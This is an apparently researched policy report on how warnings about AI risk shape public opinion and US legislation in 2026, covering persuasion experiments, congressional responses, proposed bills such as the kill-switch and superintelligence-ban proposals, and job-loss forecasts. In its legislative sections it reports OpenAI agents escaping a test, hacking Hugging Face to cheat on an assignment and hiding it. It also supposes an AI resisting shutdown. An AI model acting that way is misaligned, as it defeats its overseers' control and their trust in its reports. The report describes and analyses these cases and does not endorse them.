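Another common complaint is that describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks" or "decides", makes it seem cleverer or more dangerous than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this wording changes what readers believe. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

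Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest what to buy or watch. Each set of articles had two versions with the same substance but different wording. One version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

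The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as under the alternative. Unlike a non-significant result in an ordinary test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of reading about AI.

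The remaining 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Their views didn't change on whether AI will replace human work or on how far users and developers are to blame for harm. The results were inconclusive on loss of control, one of the main subjects of such warnings.

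The change in confidence about testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave them to everyone in the same order. If the later questions tended to get gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. This problem affects the results for the catastrophe group, because the researchers compared that group's answers only with its own earlier ones, but not the main experiment, where readers of both versions answered the same questions. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is much stronger.

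### A talk at Harvard

The most dramatic figure in this research comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

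Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer both times.

The median exaggerates the change because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median is the middle answer when all 89 are put in order, so it could be 50% or 70% but nothing in between. A few people moving up one range was enough to shift it by 20 points.

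The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk on why AI might kill everyone. Their median before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not assume that companies carry on unimpeded. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show what the public thinks, or would think after a similar talk. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Forty answered only the first, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed.

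There was no control group. Something at the event probably caused the change, since little else could have happened to the whole audience in an hour. But the effect of the arguments is hard to separate from the pressure to agree with a speaker, or from the effect of just thinking about the question. Comparing the audience with people who heard a sceptic for the same length of time would have helped.

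The differences within the audience are more relevant to legislators. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, the mean estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's estimate fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Most parliamentarians who met García Martínez knew little about AI, so they may be closer to the newcomers than to the experts. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour with one advocate is a weak reason for greater confidence, so a legislator who has just had a persuasive briefing should probably hear from someone else before making a decision.

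### Wording or content

| Study | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Story, expert information or background; ethical or economic subject | Stories and information both beat background; subject made no difference |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of the headlines | Extinction headlines raised existential concern by about a quarter of a point out of five |
| Hou and colleagues, neutral articles | Human-like or technical wording | Little or no difference |
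| Hou and colleagues, catastrophe articles | Before and after reading | Clear change in 2 of 13 measures |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk | Mean estimate rose by 6 points |

Hou and colleagues lean towards the conclusion that content changes people's views and wording doesn't, which is plausible but has exceptions. Changing the subject from ethics to economics, a change of content, made no difference to legislators' clicks. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, wording alone moved support for an option by 50 percentage points, though participants were choosing between programmes they had never heard of, while most people already have some opinion about AI.

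The catastrophe articles were also a poor match for the neutral ones. They came from different sources and were arguments rather than explanations of a technology. Hou and colleagues didn't edit the articles' language, so the wording may have differed too.

None of these studies isolates the effect of vividness. To do that, researchers would have to write two versions of a warning with the same facts and probabilities, one in dry language and one with striking images, and give each to a random half of the participants. Schiff and Schiff's stories and fact sheets come closest, but a story about a wrongful arrest contains different facts from a fact sheet. It is therefore unclear whether vividness adds to the effect of a warning about AI.

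### How long the effects last

The experiments on AI messages measured opinions within minutes of the message, while a bill can take months to reach a vote. Research on persuasion about other subjects suggests that most of a message's effect disappears in that time.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people after five to ten months, with a median of ten. By then, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, and the remaining human effect was too small to detect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), chatbots argued that social media is good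 for mental health whenever a participant raised the subject. This initially shifted an index of opinions by 0.173. About nine weeks after the researchers stopped the chatbots from doing this, the effect was 0.027, or 16% of its original size.

The studies had different subjects and methods, so their percentages don't form a single curve. A two-way conversation tends to persuade people more than reading does, so a leaflet may start with a smaller effect. But if the effect of a talk like the one at Harvard faded at the rate in the ten-month study, a rise of 6 points would shrink to less than 1 point. Campaigners who want a lasting effect would then have to repeat the message or get a commitment soon after it, such as a signature on a public statement.

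### Opposing arguments and support for laws

Messages also have to persuade people who hear opposing arguments. A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters presented proposals for regulating AI alongside counterarguments and asked respondents to choose between options. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the alternative was a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also examines whether preferences hold when the wording of questions changes, and concludes that most voters want neither a ban nor unregulated development.

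A counterargument in a survey question is much weaker than an advertising campaign by companies that oppose a bill. "Standards" is also an easy choice when the alternatives are a ban and doing nothing. The poll suggests that support for some regulation is fairly robust, but some of the 78% would probably stop supporting standards once a law specified who must meet them and what they would cost.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals, shown in pairs, in December 2025. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules, and the researchers varied these features separately to measure the effect of each. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal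 if it favoured safety. This was about four times the effect of either of the other features, though the result in China was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. This doesn't show that frightening people would increase their support for safety rules, because people who already liked regulation may be quicker to see risks.

A message can also change someone's beliefs without persuading them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms than about existential risk.

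Campaigners may be able to combine messages about current problems with warnings of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. The consultancy recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then discussing catastrophe. This order is sensible for holding an audience's attention, but turning a dial during a message is even less like voting for a law than clicking on a link is. The tests also had no comparison group to show whether the order mattered.

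Other experiments from 2026 deal with AI's economic effects. One, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), included 11,418 people in three countries. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, according to its registration, shows people videos and measures outcomes including their support for AI regulation.

### Why legislators are hard to study

Apart from Schiff and Schiff's emails, the evidence about messages on AI comes almost entirely from people who don't make policy. Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at "elite" respondents, meaning people with high incomes, a lot of education, and managerial or professional jobs. These respondents preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Legislators resemble this group more than the average survey respondent, so a result from the general public may overstate how much legislators favour safety. *How new issues become polarized*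 reports a survey of 129 legislators from 44 states, but its purpose was to study partisanship, not to test messages.

One reason for the shortage is that there are few national legislators. Suppose all 535 members of Congress took part in an experiment in which half read each version of a message, then said whether they supported a bill. If opinion were about evenly divided, support would have to differ between the two halves by about 12 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 British MPs, it would have to differ by about 28 points. Most of the effects in the studies above are modest, so an experiment on either group could easily miss them.

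Congressional aides would be easier to study, since there are thousands of them. A test with 2,000 aides could detect a difference of about six points, and researchers could ask the same people again when the bill came to a vote.

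## Warnings about superintelligence and the laws proposed in response

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't recommend any policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until this had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely.

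Legislators sometimes quote such warnings in bills. In March 2026 a draft bill from Senator Sanders's office (2026) quoted the 2025 statement and a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The bill would stop companies building AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

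### Jacob Coxon's post

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months. On X he warned that the people developing AI sincerely think "it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Solender reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen in the next few years.

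Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not evidence that he was right. His claim was also about what developers believe, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. A legislator who wanted to act on the warning would have had to ask how likely these researchers thought extinction was and how many of their colleagues agreed.

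By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, which Congress creates for a particular subject.

The following day Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that on 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, cyberattacks and China's access to advanced chips. Some House Democrats wanted to postpone the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

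But Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. He told CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

### The "hoax" reply and other Republican views

Trump dismissed the warnings on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

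*Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports other Republicans' more specific reasons for doubt. Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency" and asked why executives who were so worried didn't stop work at their own companies. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected large companies of wanting regulation that would hurt smaller rivals. Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject was too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year.

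Downing's question is fair, but a company that stops alone may lose its customers and staff to a rival that carries on, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first. Norman's objection is harder to dismiss, given how few technical staff Congress has, but it is a better argument for hiring more than for leaving the subject alone.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, wanted to act soon because of recent "warning shots" and feared "a Chernobyl moment". He read Trump's post as an attack on excessive regulation rather than on all oversight. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and Downing is a former research scientist, so a lack of technical training doesn't explain their disagreement about urgency.

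### What the bills would do

The "warning shots" included an incident in July, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, gives the most dramatic account, in which more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

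Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" so that people can turn an AI system off. Solender describes the requirement as covering any AI system, while eNCA describes what appears to be the same bill as covering only the most powerful ones. An advantage of both versions is that people could switch a system off without first deciding whether it is AGI.

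A kill switch only helps if someone knows when to use it, so it wouldn't have helped during the nearly two weeks when OpenAI didn't know about the breach. A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. A bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, deals more directly with detection. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards that let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks, monitor it and cut off its access.

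The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes much further. They announced it on 3 September and presented the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and the department's approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

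Sanders's office presents the bill as holding companies to their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology became too dangerous to operate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

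### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in the elections on 3 November and will take control in January. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of extinction.

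AI then became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI. It suggested a select committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's answer, which included independent evaluation of leading AI companies, a committee of both chambers, limits on recursive self-improvement, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda for months.

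Hickok and Rotenberg want whoever wins to hold the discussions in public. They argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by running much of the Senate's work on AI through closed meetings.

| Proposal or measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | Not passed |
| Lieu–Moran kill switch | Not passed |
| Lawler–Gottheimer standards for agents | Not passed |
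| Select or joint committee on AI | Widely discussed, not created |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Three members, from both parties, are launching it |
| Voluntary federal security review of new models | Began in August, before Coxon's post |
| Faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight | Governor Newsom ordered it in September |

The main new institution in Congress is the caucus, which is only an informal group. George Whitesides, one of the caucus's Democratic founders, rejects the choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a stronger body, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also argues for a joint committee in *A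 Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026). Solender found in September that some members disliked the idea because a new panel might take work from existing committees.

The new majority will still need Republican help. Hickenlooper's letter says Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The kill switch is more likely to become law than the ban because it already has a Republican sponsor and requires much less of companies.

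### What the Sanders–Casar bill counts as superintelligence

The sponsors' definition changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that matches people is AGI on most definitions, so this would have banned AGI while calling it superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the later bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. This is narrower, but still sets a much lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly everything.

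Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because a model that sets off a warning, unlike a banned one, can stay in use while officials investigate.

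The table applies these descriptions to Claude Fable 5.2. The answers are inferences from how reporters and the sponsors describe the bill, and a court would need the bill's exact text.

| Description | Would it cover Claude Fable 5.2? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (early summary) | Probably |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (later text) | Perhaps, if "people" means average adults; probably not if it means experts |
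| Could carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Probably not, but nobody can test this directly |
| Can help design weapons of mass destruction | Depends on how much help counts |
| Can deceive humans | Yes, and so would much older chatbots |
| Can modify its own functions | Depends on whether writing code for its own software counts |

The ability to deceive is the broadest item, because any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has it. A literal ban would cover nearly every language model on the market, which is presumably not what Casar intends, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Self-modification is also hard to define. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) describes current frontier models as already writing their own internal code, though people still decide whether to use it.

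Vague wording is a serious problem in a law that can send people to prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The bill could avoid this by specifying tests and the scores that count as failing. One test could measure how much a model improves a novice's success at a dangerous laboratory task.

The pause uses a much clearer rule. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times the threshold, although the model is now far behind the most advanced ones.

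A developer can work out this figure before training begins, without arguing about intelligence. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because it includes old models that nobody fears and could miss a newer one whose developers found a more efficient training method.

### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

Trump instead describes superintelligence as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations in the speech where he renamed AI, adding that America was ahead of China "by a lot". He may have meant AI in general, but either way, framing it as a race favours building quickly, avoiding new restrictions and refusing international control.

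The race frame is reasonable if the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage and could control what it had built. Without that control, it wouldn't benefit from finishing first. Trump's claim of a large lead is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's warning that emergency legislation would lose the race, because a country that is far ahead can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead.

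An example shows when racing makes sense. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the United States and a Chinese victory is worth −1. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, but there is a 20% chance that AI escapes control and ruins both. If only one races, it can take more care, and the chance falls to 10%. The table shows the average result for the United States if it considers such a disaster five times as bad as losing to China, and if it considers it 20 times as bad.

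| | Disaster is 5 times as bad | Disaster is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| US pauses, China races | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| US races, China pauses | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused. To do that, they would need an agreement and a way to check that the other side was keeping it. In the second column, pausing is better whatever the other country does, so the United States should pause even without a treaty. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about China can still disagree about a pause because they differ on how likely or how bad a loss of control would be.

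Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and his bill would require the government to seek such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what such a treaty could contain. It acknowledges that inspections might leak sensitive information and that limits would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but concludes that racing is more dangerous. Amodei would accept a verifiable pause that included China, but thinks one is unlikely. In the meantime, he wants democracies to regulate the pace of development while using chip export controls and better security to slow China down. Concern about China can therefore lead to more regulation as well as less.

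Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. In November 2023 China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. China's signature weakens the argument that an agreement is pointless because Beijing doesn't care about the risk. But the declaration commits China to nothing, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. A Chinese offer to accept inspections would be much stronger evidence.

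### Mueller's case against the idea of AGI

Some critics think both the ban and the race start from a mistake. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is an illusion that distorts and distracts from the regulation of digital technology. He sees three connected fallacies in predictions of catastrophe: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have human-like goals and a desire to survive, and that superior intelligence will give it unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

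A system can be dangerous without having general intelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much weaker than people at many things, and only needed to be good at computing. "General intelligence" is poorly defined, as the many rival definitions of AGI show. This doesn't weaken warnings about particular abilities, but it may weaken a law that depends on identifying AGI.

Mueller has a good point about how people talk about AI as if it had human-like goals. Sanders's office quotes messages that the escaped agents sent each other, including "OH MY GOD!" and "We should obey collective". Readers could easily infer excitement or loyalty from these words, but a model that learned from human writing can produce them whether or not it feels anything. The best reply is that the danger doesn't depend on feelings. OpenAI gave the agents an assignment, and breaking the rules helped them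 complete it. A system might similarly resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

The third objection is the strongest. A brilliant person still needs money, equipment and other people's cooperation, and so does an AI system. Stories that go directly from "very intelligent" to "unstoppable" leave out most of the difficult steps. However, a system could do great harm with far less than unlimited power, and it could get some of the power it needs by breaking into computers, stealing money or persuading people to help. Legislators can use Mueller's point by asking a witness who predicts catastrophe to describe the steps that would lead to it, and then looking for places where a law could block one of them.

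Mueller's criticism therefore damages some bills more than others. A ban that relies on a broad comparison with human intelligence is quite vulnerable to it. Lawler and Gottheimer's proposal on tracking software agents on a network would make sense even if Mueller were right about everything.

### Did the warning cause the response?

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill announced it five days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused it. They cited the July escape and similar incidents as reasons for the bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) also connects Congress's interest in AI to these attacks, and reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face.

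The political preparation had begun even earlier. In June, the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described a House Democratic panel choosing AI policies in case the party won the midterms. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by 14 September. Members probably did not draft most of them in the six days after Coxon's post.

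The evidence that the post attracted attention is much stronger. Luna called for a special session the next day, and so many members speaking out within three days would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated to the post. But the July incident probably made legislators more willing to believe Coxon, so the two causes are hard to separate. Causes are also hard to separate in the following week, when Amodei's essay appeared. The essay may have been partly a response to Coxon, or Amodei may have been planning it already.

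A researcher could learn more by counting members' statements about AI each day from July onwards, and noting which mentioned Coxon, the escaped agents or China. If the number had already been rising steadily before 8 September, that would suggest the post had less influence. Interviews with staff about when they began drafting each bill would also help.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The election has probably improved their chances more than the post did. Johnson could ignore dozens of worried members in September because his party decided which bills reached the floor, but it will lose that power in January.

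## Predictions of job losses and their use in policy

Warnings of job losses often come with a number and a date, which makes them easier to check than warnings of extinction. Two predictions from 2025 became especially prominent, one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives no model, survey or calculation behind either figure. The prediction was the judgement of an AI expert who isn't a labour economist.

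The predicted loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs could account for a rise in unemployment to 10%, but not to 20%. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and the unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026. An increase to 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and an increase to 20% about 27 million. If the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs caused the whole increase, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs in the first case and 54 million in the second. The second figure is nearly a third of the labour force, so 20% unemployment would require large losses among other workers too.

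Other people soon simplified the claim. Morris (2025) reported in Fortune the same day that the cuts could come within five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20%, leaving out the lower figure. In November Senator Josh Hawley used Amodei's range to promote a bill but attributed it to unnamed "experts", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). The trade news site ESG Dive then reported Hawley as noting that AI "is projected" to drive unemployment up *by* as much as 20%. It named no source for the projection, and Amodei had said only that unemployment "could" rise *to* that level.

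Amodei's message has also changed, so a legislator could accurately quote him in support of either optimism or pessimism about jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why*, traces the change from a January essay that called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" to a more optimistic account in May, in which people whose jobs are 90% automated do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. In June Amodei was pessimistic again, and suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

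### The 97 million jobs in the Sanders report

On 6 October 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, under Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. The report estimated that AI and other automation could replace 97 million American jobs over ten years, nearly two-thirds of the roughly 152 million jobs in the government's 2023 occupational survey.

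The staff based the figure largely on a chatbot's ratings. They started with a government database of the tasks in each occupation, which had detailed lists for 774 occupations and 15,638 tasks in all. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model sorted each task by whether, within ten years, technology could automate it fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

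Using a language model to sort thousands of tasks is a reasonable way to save time, although the staff don't mention checking its answers against anyone else's. A bigger problem is how they converted the task ratings, which are at best estimates of what technology will be able to do, into numbers of displaced workers. They didn't explain the formula or allow for what automation would cost, whether customers would buy more, or what new jobs might appear. This conversion produced the precise-looking estimates that 89% of fast food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses would be displaced.

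The report warns that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describes its estimate as one possible future in which companies push automation aggressively. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) said the analysis came from ChatGPT. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* did too, but its headline attributed the figure to a "Senate report", which sounds like the work of the whole Senate rather than one party's committee staff.

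The staff also cited Amodei's warning and said Goldman Sachs had predicted the "loss" of 300 million jobs worldwide. Goldman Sachs had written that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, not that they would all be lost.

### Four quantities that headlines confuse

The first quantity is the share of tasks that AI could do. A German online tool scores tax clerks at 100% because software could perform virtually all their core tasks. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which used the tool in an experiment with employers, warns against reading such scores as predictions, since adoption also depends on regulation, demand and how firms organise work. OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and tests on paid freelance projects also concern what AI can do, so a system could meet the definition and do well on the tests before many people lost their jobs.

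A job is exposed if AI could do or help with a large share of its tasks. An exposed worker might lose their job or might become more productive. Jobs lost are positions that employers eliminate, and net job loss is that number minus new positions. Unemployment counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. These quantities can move in different directions. For example, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) points out that job losses in an occupation can rise while its total employment grows.

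Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and AI can do half the tasks of 400 of them. If every task takes equally long, AI could do 20% of the country's work, and 40% of its jobs are exposed to AI. Neither percentage is a forecast of job losses. The number of those 400 jobs that would remain is 400 times the share of the work people still do, times the new demand for what these workers produce as a fraction of the old. The rest would be lost, though new jobs elsewhere would reduce the net loss.

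| Employers who adopt AI | Demand for the work | New jobs elsewhere | Net jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Half | Unchanged | 0 | 100 |
| All | Unchanged | 0 | 200 |
| All | Rises by 50% | 0 | 100 |
| All | Rises by 50% | 60 | 40 |
| All | Doubles | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei appealed to this idea in May. The more of each job AI does, the more demand has to grow to preserve employment. To keep all 400 people employed, demand has to double if AI does half of each job and rise tenfold if AI does 90%, as in Amodei's example. People might well buy twice as much legal advice if it became cheap, but buying ten times as much is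 harder to imagine. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which leaves less time for new demand to appear.

Even a loss of 200 jobs wouldn't necessarily mean 20% unemployment. If 50 of the people who lost them stopped looking for work, the official rate would be 150 out of 950, or about 16%.

Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 40 of the 400 workers retire or leave each year, employers could eliminate 100 positions in two and a half years by not replacing them. These cuts would not appear in a count of layoffs, but young people looking for their first job would find far fewer openings.

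### Employment in 2026

Some economists see roughly this pattern in the United States. Stanford researchers studied payroll records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found no widespread job losses associated with AI. But among workers aged 22–25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment in June 2026 was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed work. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the gap had been 15% a year earlier and came mainly from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

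The 19% figure comes from comparing two groups, and the researchers say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused, so it doesn't show that AI has destroyed 19% of these young people's jobs. The evidence for AI as a cause is that the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, kept growing after interest rates peaked, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The evidence against is that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

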